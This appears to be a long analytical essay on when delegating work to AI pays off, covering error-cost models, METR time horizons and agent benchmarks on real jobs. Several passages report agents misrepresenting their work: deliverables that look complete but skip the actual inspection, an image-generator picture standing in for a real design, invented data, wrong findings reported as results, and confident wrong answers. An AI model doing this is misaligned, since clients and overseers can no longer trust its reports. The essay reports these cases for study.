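If asking a colleague costs £5 and a wrong action costs £50, delegating to the AI is worthwhile only when its chance of being right is above 90%. Misjudging that chance in either direction shifts the point at which someone delegates and raises the expected cost. Suppose the true chances are spread evenly between 0 and 100%. Someone who judges them perfectly pays an average of £4.75 per task. Overestimating every chance by 10 points adds 25 pence, and overestimating by 20 points adds £1. Doubling the error quadruples the added cost, so in this example a rough sense of where the AI fails captures most of the benefit, while serious overconfidence is much more expensive.

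### More coverage and higher stakes

In Gans's model, a better AI has more known points. Doubling λ halves the average error. In the £100 example, the error falls from 2 to 1, R rises from 0.75 to 1.5, and staff who lost £10 per task now gain £10. The new points only divide existing gaps, so error does not rise on any task.

Adding points shortens the gaps but leaves them just as uneven relative to their average. Doubling the number of supports under the bridge shortens the spans to 1 and 4 metres, but the longer ones still make up 80% of the crossing. With randomly scattered points, the standard deviation of the gaps equals their average at every λ, and the gap around a typical task is always twice the average gap. Gans suggests that this helps explain why surprising failures persist while benchmark scores improve.

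A constant ratio does not mean a constant risk, because q is an absolute limit. A calibrated user whose tolerance for error stays the same would decline 39% of tasks at R = 1, 12% at R = 2 and 4% at R = 3. The expected cost of not knowing where AI fails nearly disappears for this user as R rises.

The constant ratio also comes from the assumption that new knowledge lands at random. Gans shows that the expected error is (1 + CV²)/(6λ), where CV is the standard deviation of the gaps divided by their average. CV is 1 for random points and 0 for evenly spaced ones, so perfectly even coverage would halve the error without adding any points. Developers who wanted to reduce the error would fill the longest gaps, because a new point in the middle of a gap reduces the average error in proportion to the square of the gap's length. Filling a gap twice as long therefore reduces the error four times as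 much. A benchmark that weights all gaps equally scores both the same, so developers working towards such scores have little reason to prefer the long ones.

Users may not hold q constant either. If λ doubles while people move to work where errors cost twice as much relative to the benefit, q halves and R does not change, so users are as exposed as before even though the new AI is better at every task. If a firm moves from £100 tasks to £1,000 tasks, and the value of unaided work and the cost of errors also grow tenfold, q and R stay the same but every loss is ten times larger. The model doesn't show whether people move to riskier work as AI improves, so answering that requires evidence on actual use.

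Large errors can also do disproportionate harm, for example when a mistake in a contract leads to a lawsuit. Gans adds a penalty that grows with the square of the error. If this penalty carries the same weight as the original one, the blind user should adopt only when R is at least about 1.9, rather than 1. People with a lot to lose may do better with an AI that has a higher average error but fewer very bad gaps.

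### Effort, checking and persuasion

Gans extends the basic model, which has no checking, by letting a worker learn the exact error on a task at a fixed cost before deciding whether to use the output. Compared with delegating everything, checking is worthwhile whenever its cost is below the gap in the table. At R = 3, that gap is about 1% of the benefit of a perfect answer. He also considers a worker who saves effort by delegating. If the saving is worth half the benefit of a perfect answer, the worker delegates everything once R reaches 0.67, although the organisation loses on average until R reaches 1.

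In real work, people choose how thoroughly to check, and some are much better at it than others. Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification Under AI*, build a model around that choice. A worker can do a task alone, delegate it without checking, or delegate it and check with some amount of effort, redoing the task if they find an error. If the AI is right with probability p_a, the worker alone with probability p_w, and checking catches a share φ of the AI's errors, then delegation with checking succeeds with probability

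p_a + (1 − p_a) × φ × p_w.

In one illustration, the AI is right 65% of the time and the worker 75%. The worker must catch at least 38% of the AI's errors to do as well with the AI as alone.

A worker who checks too poorly for checking to be worthwhile may still prefer to delegate. In the same illustration, the difference between success and failure is worth 14 units to the worker and 26 to the employer, and the employer bears 30% of the worker's effort. Suppose doing the task takes 2 units of effort. By delegating without a check, the worker loses 10% of 14, or 1.4, and saves 2. The employer loses 10% of 26, or 2.6, and saves 0.6. Delegating therefore leaves the worker 0.6 units better off per task and the employer 2 units worse off, even though the worker knows exactly how accurate the AI is.

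As in the theory about recruiters, a better AI can therefore make the results worse. If the AI were right only 55% of the time, the same worker would lose 2.8 by delegating, so they would do the task alone and succeed 75% of the time. When the AI improves to 65%, the worker delegates and the success rate drops by 10 points. It doesn't return to 75% until the AI is right 75% of the time. Huang and colleagues find that workers who overestimate the AI make this loss larger, and that workers who check well gain from AI throughout.

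Huang and colleagues also show how to fit the model to real data, using one clinician who read 38 chest X-ray cases. The clinician matched the experts on all 14 possible findings in 44.7% of cases when working alone and 39.5% with AI, while the AI alone matched them in 36.8%. With AI, the clinician took about a third less time. These figures imply that the clinician caught only 9% of the AI's errors and would have needed to catch 28% to break even. The gap in the clinician's accuracy is just two cases, though, and the researchers present the exercise as a demonstration of the method, not a test of the theory.

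*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that people will be increasingly tempted to skip checking. Computing power makes tasks cheaper to automate, but checking becomes more expensive as tasks get longer and more complex, because feedback arrives later and few experts can judge the work. For some tasks, checking would then be possible but cost more than it is worth. This argument is also theoretical, and it would not hold if AI made checking cheaper at a similar rate.

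None of these models accounts for how convincing an error is. In Gans's model, harm depends only on the size of an error, so the blind user suffers the full harm of a sales forecast that is a hundred times too high, even though most people would notice and discard it. That makes blind delegation look more harmful than it is. The omission can also make it look less harmful than it is. Huang and colleagues assume that a worker who catches an error then redoes the task as well as if they had never seen the AI's answer, but a convincing wrong answer can stay in someone's mind. If it lowered the worker's accuracy on the second attempt from 75% to 60%, they would have to catch 48% of the AI's errors to break even, instead of 38%.

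## Delegating long tasks to AI agents

In the models by Gans and by Huang and colleagues, a task is one request with one answer, which the person uses or doesn't. A person can give an AI agent a whole job in one request.

Suppose a manager asks an agent for a report comparing the profits of ten competitors. The agent finds each company's accounts, copies the figures, converts the currencies, builds a spreadsheet, draws charts and writes a summary. For one company, it copies six months' profit instead of a full year's. Even if it does everything after that correctly, the report will rank that company far too low. A manager doing the same job with a chatbot, one request at a time, would have had a chance to see the half-year figure next to its date. With the agent, the manager sees only the finished report, in which the formulas add up and the chart matches the table.

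The job also contains steps both inside and outside the frontier, and the manager delegates them all at once. The consultants who pasted the whole brand case into GPT-4 chose not to look at the intermediate work, but people who use agents usually skip it by default.

### Twenty steps in a row

If a job succeeds only when all n of its steps succeed, and each step succeeds independently with probability p, the job succeeds with probability pⁿ.

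| Reliability of each step | Chance that 20 steps are all right | Chance that 100 steps are all right |
|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 98% | 90% |
| 99% | 82% | 37% |
| 95% | 36% | 0.6% |

An agent that gets 19 out of 20 single steps right will probably seem reliable to someone testing it one step at a time, yet nearly two thirds of its 20-step jobs would contain an error. To get 95% of those jobs right, the agent could make only about one mistake in 390 steps. A user would need to see nearly 1,200 steps in a row without a mistake to be fairly sure it was that good.

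A jagged agent is more reliable on some steps than on others, which makes it less dependable on long jobs than its average score implies. Suppose a job has 19 steps that the agent gets right 99.9% of the time and one that it gets right 40% of the time. The average reliability is 96.9%, and 20 steps at that rate would all succeed 53% of the time, but the actual chance is 39%. For any given average, the chance of getting every step right is always lower when reliability varies between steps.

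The formula is too pessimistic in other ways. Many jobs survive a small mistake, and agents can notice their errors and go back.

### When the agent corrects itself

An agent that writes a program can run it, read the error message and try again. Suppose each attempt at a step succeeds with probability p, and the agent catches a share φ of its errors and retries those steps once. Each step then succeeds with probability p + (1 − p) × φ × p, the same formula Huang and colleagues use for a person checking an AI's work.

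| Reliability of each step | No self-correction | Catches half of its errors | Catches 80% of its errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 82% | 90% | 96% |
| 95% | 36% | 59% | 79% |

On 20-step jobs with 95% reliability per step, catching half the errors helps a lot, but the agent still fails two in five.

Self-correction works best when something outside the agent signals the error, as when a program fails to run. Nothing signals the error in the half-year profit figure. An agent that lacks the knowledge to do a step often can't tell that it has done the step badly. In the uneven job above, if the agent caught 80% of its errors on the 19 easy steps and none on the hard one, its chance of success would rise only from 39% to 40%.

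A second agent can do the checking instead. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and the company Scale AI test agents on freelance projects. The center's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes worker agents as overly optimistic about their own output. The testers therefore had a separate critic agent open each deliverable, take screenshots and compare it with the client's brief. The worker revised until the critic approved the work or the budget ran out. The testers found that this improved the results, though they don't say by how much.

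Their AI judge graded newer models' finished work too leniently. They had tuned it on older models, where its acceptance rate matched the human one, but it accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while human evaluators accepted 6.25%. Even if the judge passed every project that the humans passed, about two thirds of the work it approved would have failed with a client. The critic in the loop is a different system, but it presumably misses some of the same problems, and a critic that approves work too easily ends the revisions too early.

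### METR's time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, introduced the most widely used measure of how long a task an agent can handle. This measure, the 50% time horizon, is the length of task that an AI has a 50% chance of completing, based on how long the task takes a human expert.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how METR measures an agent's time horizon. METR pays professionals with about five years' experience on average to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity as fast as they can, and averages the times of the successful attempts. For some tasks it has no reliable human times and uses experts' estimates. It then runs the agent six times on each task and fits a curve that predicts success from the human time. The horizon is the human time at which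 the curve predicts a 50% chance of success. It does not measure how long an agent can work unattended, and agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

The latest time horizons come from *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, METR, 20 November 2026). Public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers, up from about an hour in March 2025, and the horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months.

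A 50% horizon is the task length at which the agent fails as often as it succeeds, a failure rate few people would accept from a colleague. A three-day horizon is therefore not a good reason to hand over three days' work. A rough estimate can assume that the agent runs the same risk of a fatal mistake in every hour's worth of work.

| Success rate that the person wants | Longest task, if the 50% horizon is 27 hours |
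|---|---|
| 50% | 27 hours |
| 80% | 8.7 hours |
| 95% | 2 hours |
| 99% | 23 minutes |

METR fits a different curve, so the real figures will differ. It also publishes an 80% horizon, but not a 99% one, which would need many more tasks to measure, most of them very short.

The 50% success rate is also an average across tasks. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, an agent running GPT-5, whose horizon was about two and a quarter hours, always succeeded on around a third, always failed on around a third and had mixed results on the rest. Running it again therefore helps less than it would if every task were a coin toss, in which case three attempts would produce at least one success on 87.5% of tasks. If only the mixed third are coin tosses, the figure is 62.5%. Someone also has to recognise which attempt was right.

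Results were similar on longer tasks. Ajeya Cotra of METR looked at 19 software tasks that would take a person more than eight hours, and reports that Claude Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time but only four reliably. Although the 14 better indicate what the model is capable of, the four are a better guide to what to delegate without checking.

Short tasks aren't necessarily safe to delegate either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks that take people two minutes were about as hard for the systems as tasks that take people 30 minutes. Beyond 30 minutes, difficulty rose steadily with length. An AI may therefore be nearly as likely to fail a five-minute task as a 25-minute one.

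### Cleaner than real work

METR also acknowledges that its tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions and automatic scoring, and that its human times are for someone new to the project. So a two-hour METR task is closer to what a freelancer could do in two hours than to what an experienced employee does in an afternoon. Agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when METR scored their work as a whole instead of by automatic tests.

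The November report also covers tasks that require judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam (2026) compares METR's trend with figures that OpenAI and Google have published about AI use inside their own companies. He calculates that the METR-based horizon at 80% success is 33 times OpenAI's internal one and 41 times Google's. The size of the gap is uncertain, partly because Naam estimated the METR figures from models' scores on a general index of capability. He also discusses the objection that some of the companies' real tasks may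 have been impossible. METR's own caveats would lead readers to expect a gap in this direction. Naam's title is unfair to the chart, which measures what METR says it measures, but it is a reasonable criticism of using the chart to plan everyday work.

The horizon is imprecise even by METR's own estimates. Cotra (2026) notes in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that Opus 4.6's horizon of about 12 hours had a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. As of January, METR (2026) had measured human times for only five of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that the doubling time hardly changed under different assumptions, but that a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. A 27-hour horizon could then be anywhere from 12 to 62 hours.

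### How often agents finish real jobs

Several groups have now given agents complete jobs and judged the result as an employer or client would. The broadest test is *Agents' Last Exam* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2026), from the University of California, Berkeley. Its 1,490 tasks came from more than 250 experts in 55 fields and were based on projects the experts had already completed, often over days or weeks. The agents worked on virtual computers with the relevant professional software, and each run could last up to five hours. Computer code scored nearly all the results against the experts' own.

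GPT-5.5 in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, did best, earning full marks on 24.0% of the public tasks. The 26.2% reported in press coverage such as PYMNTS's *AI Agents Fail 3 Out of 4 Real Job Tasks* (2026) comes from an earlier version of the paper. Claude Fable 5 in Anthropic's Claude Code reached 22.0%. Sun and colleagues divided the public tasks into three overlapping tiers by difficulty, and GPT-5.5's results show how much work it left unfinished.

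| Tier | Tasks | Earned full marks | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near-Term | 67 | 38.1% | 64.7 |
| Full-Spectrum | 55 | 22.7% | 36.0 |
| Last-Exam | 38 | 0% | 11.2 |

In the easiest tier, the agent completed most of the work but got everything right on fewer than two tasks in five. The same combination scores 82% on Terminal-Bench, a popular test of command-line work, so its high score on short technical tasks was a poor guide to its performance on these jobs.

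The Remote Labor Index, the freelance test by Scale AI and the Center for AI Safety, uses commissions from platforms such as Upwork, in 23 sectors from architecture to jewellery design. Human evaluators compare the agent's work with what a paid professional delivered, and the agent succeeds only if its version is at least as good. Human Resources Director's *Your AI agent isn’t as capable as you think, research finds* (2026) reported in June that the best agent had succeeded on 4.17% of projects, up from 2.5% at the launch in late 2025. Udari Madhushani Sehwag of Scale AI said in the article that she didn't expect a rapid jump.

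In the Center for AI Safety's later update, Fable 5 reached 15.8%, Claude Opus 4.8 reached 8.3% and GPT-5.5 reached 6.3%. Some of the improvement may come from the set-up, because the testers gave the new models up to 24 hours per project, better tools and the critic agent. The default budget per project was $150 for Fable 5, which costs more to run, and $50 for the others.

In the same test, agents' success did not fall as the time a professional had needed went up, so the length of a job may be a poor predictor of agents' success outside software. Transcribing music is quick for a skilled person but beyond current agents, while some digital art that takes a person hours takes agents minutes. METR's horizon would therefore be the wrong measure for a freelance client to use in deciding what to delegate.

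Epoch AI, a research institute that studies AI progress, tested newer models on its own staff's work, such as designing graphics and planning research projects. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, graded the output by the standards they apply to employees. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored highest, meeting 65% of the requirements on average, but Epoch would have rejected every piece of work or sent it back for revision. Hong and colleagues warn that this score does not put the models two thirds of the way to automating the work, because they may have met the easier requirements.

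The test makes agents look somewhat worse than they are because it includes only tasks that they couldn't yet do to Epoch's standard. Epoch removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart in one try, and it now partly automates that step.

### Failures that looked finished

Many of these failures would be hard to see from the end product. In Epoch's test, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models and set the limit on their output length too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported the missing answers as a key finding about what the models could do. The analysis may have been sound given the data, but the early error carried through to the conclusion, and a reader who didn't check the settings would have learned something false about the models.

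One Berkeley task gave an agent nine chest X-rays. On each, two readers had each drawn a box around an area of suspected atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung, and the agent had to look at the image and choose the better box. It delivered all three required tables, with every row filled in for all nine cases, but scored 0.33. According to the logs, the agent inspected only a few images in detail and relied on the boxes' coordinates and rules of thumb for the later ones.

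In the freelance test, a client wanted a floor plan and photorealistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 supplied an attractive picture made with an image generator. The 3D model that the picture should have been based on was misshapen and had no surface textures. A client could discover this only by opening the model in the right software, and a builder using the picture would have no actual design to work from. Sehwag illustrates the same problem with a window that looks good but has the wrong dimensions.

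Sun and colleagues also sorted the failures of one combination, Claude Opus 4.7 in Claude Code, by cause:

- 30% came from a wrong strategy, such as ignoring a stated constraint
- 25% came from a gap in specialist knowledge
- 17% came from stopping early or leaving out part of the deliverable
- 10% came from output in the wrong format or place
- 8% came from bugs or miscalculations
- 6% came from invented data or results
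- 4% came from trouble operating graphical software

A person with no expertise could probably spot missing parts and wrong formats, which make up 27% of the failures. Most of the others would take specialist knowledge or a look at the process to spot. This split is rough, because language models analyzed the failed runs and assigned the categories, and nobody tested which failures a real client would notice.

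### What a failed job costs the person who delegated it

The Berkeley, freelance and Epoch tests all measured agents working alone. A job the agent fails on its own can still be inside the frontier if its attempt gives a person a useful start, as ChatGPT's incomplete code did for BCG's consultants. Sehwag recommends using agents this way and suggests a 30-minute task might take 10 minutes with an agent's help and a person's review.

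Whether delegating a long job works depends on the review. Suppose a job takes a person 20 hours and they get it right 95% of the time, while an agent gets it right 24% of the time, as in the Berkeley test. The person spends two hours reviewing each of the agent's results and starts from scratch when they find it wrong.

| Share of failed jobs that the review catches | Average hours per job | Jobs that end up wrong |
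|---|---|---|
| No agent | 20 | 5% |
| All | 17.2 | 4% |
| Three quarters | 13.4 | 22% |
| Half | 9.6 | 40% |

If the reviewer catches every failure, an agent that fails three times in four still saves a little time and does no harm. If the person could repair a failed job in 10 hours instead of starting again, the average would drop to 9.6 hours, which is why the partly finished work in the Berkeley results has some value. But a careless reviewer who catches half the failures also averages 9.6 hours, so a firm that tracked only hours would not notice that this reviewer sends out eight times as many bad jobs as they would have alone.

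## Whether the cost shrinks as models improve

AI agents got better at real jobs during 2026, so the loss from delegating the wrong tasks may shrink on its own. Dell'Acqua and colleagues point out that the frontier moves, and that the next model may bring any given task inside it. A better model therefore directly reduces the share of delegated tasks that lie outside. But the loss also depends on how often people accept wrong outputs and how much harm those errors do. Both depend heavily on people's habits, which change when the model does.

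### Business cases with newer models

The most direct test would be to give consultants the brand case again with a current model, but nobody appears to have published one. *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (Patel, Hosanagar and colleagues, 2026) comes closest. It tested models on 615 questions from 238 business school cases. The questions include how to value a luxury carmaker at its stock market launch and whether a hospital should promote an excellent doctor who clashes with its collaborative culture. Karim Lakhani, who helped run the consultant experiment, was one of the researchers.

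A language model marked each answer against a checklist made from the instructor's solution. Three trained people independently marked a sample as a check. The partial score is the average share of the checklist that an answer covers, and the complete score is the share of questions on which the answer covers every item.

| Model | Partial score | Complete score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 63.9% | 13.2% |
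| GPT-5 | 84.9% | 46.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 87.2% | 47.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 88.4% | 49.6% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 88.0% | 50.9% |

GPT-4 Turbo was a close successor of the model that misled BCG's consultants, so a 23-point gain over it in about two years is good evidence that many tasks like the brand case have become easier for AI. Scores on non-numerical questions rose by 21 points, so the gain was not limited to calculation.

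Progress has slowed, though. GPT-5.4 was barely better than GPT-5, and Fable 5 did no better than the much smaller Sonnet 4.6. Patel and colleagues expect progress to slow as scores approach their ceiling. That explains the slowdown in partial scores better than in complete scores, which have stalled near 50%. But some checklists may include more than any reasonable answer would contain, so the ceiling for complete scores may be below 100%.

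The brand case involved an invented company and a spreadsheet, a combination that models are still weak at. The three main models averaged 70.9% on finance questions about fictional firms and 85.9% on questions about real ones. Patel and colleagues suspect that models memorized real companies' finances from their training data.

The remaining failures are hard to anticipate. A question's discipline and type together explained only about 5% of the variation in scores, and nearly half of the variation was between questions about the same case. So a manager who has seen a model do well on one accounting question knows little about how it will do on the next.

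We can't tell from these scores whether any question falls inside or outside the frontier, because the benchmark has no baseline for people working without AI, and that baseline would differ between a new graduate and a senior partner.

In other areas, models have passed human experts within a year or two. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions written in late 2023, specialists scored 65% and the best model at the time scored 39%. Margondai and colleagues report that OpenAI's o3 scored 87.7% in December 2024. Their review also covers the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for secondary school students. Google DeepMind's systems reached silver-medal standard there in 2024, but experts first had to translate the problems into formal language, and the systems computed for days. A year later, the company's Gemini Deep Think reached gold-medal standard within the contestants'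 time limit, working from the ordinary text of the problems.

Models have also been improving faster. Epoch AI's index of general capability has risen 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The best non-reasoning models gained 6 points a year.

### Programmers who were slower with AI, then probably faster

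Among studies of people, METR's trials with experienced programmers are the best evidence of a change. In the first, from February to June 2025, 16 open-source developers listed tasks from software projects they had worked on for an average of five years, and METR randomly chose which of the 246 tasks they could use AI for. They mostly used the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, according to *IACDM* (2026), which summarises the trial. They expected AI to make them 24% faster and afterwards believed it had made them 20% faster, but it made them 19% slower.

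In August 2025, METR began a second trial with newer tools. METR (2026) reports these results, where a minus sign means tasks took less time with AI.

| Developers | Change in time per task with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2025, original 16 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Late 2025, 10 of the original group | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Late 2025, 47 new recruits | −4% | −15% to +9% |

For the returning developers, a job that takes ten hours without AI would have taken about 12 hours with AI at first and about 8 later. But both of the later intervals include zero, so neither group's result rules out that AI made no difference.

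METR considers the second trial unreliable, mainly because developers had become unwilling to work without AI. Some refused to take part. Between 30% and 50% of those surveyed said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One said they avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 by hand. Another took part but completed none of the tasks METR had assigned to be done without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, and developers who ran several agents at once struggled to say how long each task had taken.

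The missing tasks and people are probably those AI helps most, so METR thinks the true speed-up is likely larger than its estimates. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) tries to account for the missing tasks and people and estimates a speed-up of about 20%, but it deliberately uses generous assumptions.

The first trial may have had the same problem to a lesser degree. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, a participant describes holding back large open-ended tasks and tasks that seemed too important or daunting to do without AI. The slowdown therefore applies to the tasks that developers were willing to risk doing without AI. The participant also thought it would be a mistake to cite the result three months later, because newer models needed much less guidance.

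Judging by the trials, a lot of expert programming likely moved inside the frontier in under a year, at least when measured by the programmer's own time. There is also reason to distrust people's impressions of their own gains, since the developers in the first trial were wrong about whether AI had helped them.

Some of the time that programmers save with AI may become work for their colleagues. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of AI-assisted programming, cites data from Faros AI, a software company that tracks engineering teams. In its panel of 22,000 developers, individual gains had persisted by May 2026, but time spent reviewing code, bugs per developer and incidents per proposed change had all grown several times faster than those gains. Writing more code would raise bugs per developer even if quality stayed the same, but it would not by itself raise incidents per change. Faros had no comparison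 group, so something other than AI could have caused part of the increases.

### An index of jaggedness

Morris and colleagues proposed their jaggedness index partly to track whether models are becoming smoother. For each task, they work out how far the model is above or below the average person:

z = (model's score − human average) ÷ standard deviation of human scores.

They cap z at a limit such as 3 in either direction, so that one extreme result doesn't swamp the rest. The index J is then the standard deviation of the model's z-scores:

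J = √[average of (z − average z)²].

They illustrate it with the two versions of Gemini that they compared on contest maths and visual puzzles.

| | Human average (standard deviation) | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths contest, out of 15 | 6.24 (3.5) | 13.20, so z = 1.99 | 14.25, so z = 2.29 |
| Visual puzzles | 64.2% (22.8%) | 41%, so z = −1.02 | 75%, so z = 0.47 |
| Jaggedness index J | | 1.50 | 0.91 |

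J fell by about 0.6, which would mean the newer model is less jagged. Morris and colleagues offer this only as an illustration. With two tasks, J is half the gap between the two z-scores, so the result depends entirely on which tasks they picked. If they had added a third on which both models were two standard deviations below the average person, J would have been 1.70 for the older model and 1.76 for the newer one, so the newer model would have looked slightly more jagged.

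J can also fall because a model nears the maximum score on a test. Gemini 3 Pro was already close to full marks in maths, where z can't go above 2.50. Further progress in maths would barely raise its score, while any progress on the puzzles would keep lowering J.

J also doesn't measure how often a model does worse than people. A model with full marks on both tests would still have a J of 0.47. Gemini 3 Pro was above the human average on both tasks, so its J of 0.91 describes unevenness between two strengths. A manager deciding what to delegate needs to know on which tasks the model scores below the average for the kind of person who would otherwise do the work.

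### Does unevenness matter if the whole frontier grows?

The writer Tomas Pueyo, whose view Mollick summarises in One Useful Thing, thinks the unevenness of AI's abilities won't matter for long, because those abilities are growing fast while the limit of what people can do is more or less fixed. An AI might always be worse at running a vending machine than at mathematics, but that won't matter once it runs vending machines better than any person.

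This is correct by the definition of the frontier. If AI gave a better result than the person on every task, no task would be outside the frontier, even if the AI's own scores were uneven. This is easier to achieve than Pueyo's picture suggests, because the AI only has to beat whoever would otherwise do the task, and that person is rarely the best in the world. People would then lose mainly by relying on AI too little, as did the physicians who overruled GPT-4 when it was better than they were.

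Mollick replies that AI may become extraordinarily able and still never cover everything people do. His main example is memory. Language models don't permanently learn from new tasks, and this may be harder to fix than companies expect. Small gaps also have large effects, because the weakest part of a process limits its speed. Some obstacles have nothing to do with AI's abilities. A system that finds promising drugs ten times faster still has to wait for patients to enrol in trials and for regulators to read applications.

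But he doesn't expect any particular gap to last. He borrows the term "reverse salient" from the historian Thomas Hughes, who used it for a single problem that holds back a whole technical system, as in the development of electricity networks. AI improves suddenly when laboratories solve one. For more than a year, AI could write the contents of a slide presentation but couldn't make good slides. Then Google released an image generator that could draw legible text, and slides and other visual documents improved together.

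Mollick's argument is mostly about whether AI can replace people, and less about whether people will delegate badly. A bottleneck does little harm when everyone knows about it. The people who used AI to redo the Cochrane reviews knew that it couldn't email a study's authors, so a person could send the emails. This kind of unevenness could last for decades while causing almost no wrong answers.

Conversely, AI might do better than people on nearly everything, while the few exceptions look exactly like the rest. If 1% of tasks were outside the frontier and delegating each one lowered accuracy by 19 points, as in the brand case, someone who delegated everything would have an average accuracy about a fifth of a point lower than someone who could spot the exceptions. That loss is negligible unless mistakes on the exceptions also do the most harm.

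### Whether people notice the errors that remain

In 2024, Lexin Zhou and colleagues reported in *Nature* that larger language models had in one way become harder to rely on. Earlier models often avoided questions they couldn't answer, while larger ones, which developers had also trained to follow instructions, tended to give wrong answers that looked sensible. The larger models still made mistakes on questions people found easy, so users couldn't safely stop checking at any level of difficulty.

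The finding about avoidance no longer describes all leading models. DeepLearning.AI's article *GPT-5.5 Outperforms, Hallucinates* compares three models from early 2026 on the factual questions in AA-Omniscience. Of the questions each model didn't get right, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 answered 85.5% wrongly, Gemini 3.1 Pro 49.9% and Claude Opus 4.7 36.2%. On the rest, they declined or gave a partial answer. Such large differences among models of the same generation suggest that how often a model answers wrongly instead of declining depends on how developers train it, and is not an inevitable result of making it more capable.

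The finding about easy questions has held up better. *Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy* (2026) tested leading models on copying strings made up of two symbols, between 128 and about 4,000 symbols long. Every model became less accurate as the strings got longer, and all did especially badly when the same sequences kept recurring. An AI agent that can run code could copy the string that way, much as a person would copy and paste. But a model that copies a long identifier by itself may get it slightly wrong, and few people would check it symbol by symbol.

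Errors are easier to manage when people can predict them. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, examined whether predictability had kept up with accuracy in 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They ran each model five times on each of 165 research tasks that required web browsing and file handling, and 26 simulated airline customer service requests. They also reworded the instructions, made tools fail at random and asked the agents how confident they were.

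Their overall reliability score averages consistency, predictability and robustness. Consistency is how similar the outcome, steps and cost are from run to run. Predictability is how well the agent's stated confidence matches its results, and robustness is how little its accuracy falls when conditions change. They score the consistency of outcomes on each task as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed. An agent that succeeds in all five runs, or in none, scores 1. Four successes score 0.36, and three score 0.04.

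Researchers conclude that two years of rapid gains in capability brought only small improvements in reliability. Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* publishes the results and compares the least and most accurate agents.

| | Least accurate agent | Most accurate agent |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks done correctly | 16.7% | 80.0% |
| Overall reliability | 0.69 | 0.85 |
| Consistency | 0.72 | 0.77 |
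| Predictability | 0.43 | 0.81 |
| Robustness | 0.92 | 0.97 |
| Telling its own successes from its failures (0.5 is guessing) | 0.57 | 0.54 |

The overall figure understates progress. Predictability nearly doubled, but robustness, which makes up a third of the score, could hardly rise because it was already near its maximum. The consistency score depends on whether an agent takes the same steps each time, which doesn't matter to someone who only wants the right answer.

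The last row is more worrying for anyone who delegates. The most accurate agent was right four times in five, but its confidence on a task gave almost no indication of whether it had failed. A user who knew its overall failure rate would still have little idea which results to check. Rabanser and colleagues found that agents' ability to distinguish their successes from their failures had generally improved on the customer service requests, but not on the more open-ended research tasks.

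Greater capability doesn't guarantee reliability. A model that is always right is always consistent, but current models are far from that, and two models with the same accuracy can be very different to work with. People can stop giving a model the tasks it fails on if those are the same identifiable tasks every time, but not if they change each time.

That argument assumes that people find out which tasks the first model fails. Repeating a task is an easy way to detect errors, but it works only when the errors vary. *Agents don't have a capability problem. They have a comprehension problem*, by Toloka, a company that sells data and testing to AI developers, reports on the company's own office workflows. Newer versions of a model improved mostly on tasks that the previous version sometimes got right. Of the tasks that the previous version failed every time, 93% to 99% still failed after an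 upgrade. If 95% still failed after each upgrade, about 60% would still fail after ten.

Suppose an AI always gives the same wrong answer on 10 tasks out of 100 and gets another 20 right half the time, so it makes about 20 mistakes. A user who runs every task twice and investigates any disagreement catches about 5 of those mistakes and misses 15. An upgrade that fixes all 20 of the uncertain tasks cuts the mistakes to 10, but the second run catches none of them. The user misses a third fewer mistakes than before, but the share caught drops from a quarter to zero.

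Toloka has a commercial interest in showing that models need more testing, and its workflows may not resemble other people's. Still, its figures fit the expectation that the easiest failures to fix disappear first.

### When an update makes a team worse

People who work with one AI system for a while learn some of its faults, and an update can make that knowledge wrong. Gagan Bansal and colleagues showed in 2019 that a more accurate version of an AI can for this reason lower the performance of the person and the AI together.

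Suppose a clerk has 100 invoices to classify, and the AI gets all 90 domestic ones right and all 10 foreign ones wrong. The clerk has learned this and classifies the foreign ones by hand with 95% accuracy, so together they get 99.5 out of 100 right on average. After an update, the AI gets every foreign invoice right but five domestic ones wrong, which raises its accuracy from 90% to 95%. If the clerk keeps the old routine, the joint result falls to 94.5, because nobody is checking the domestic invoices.

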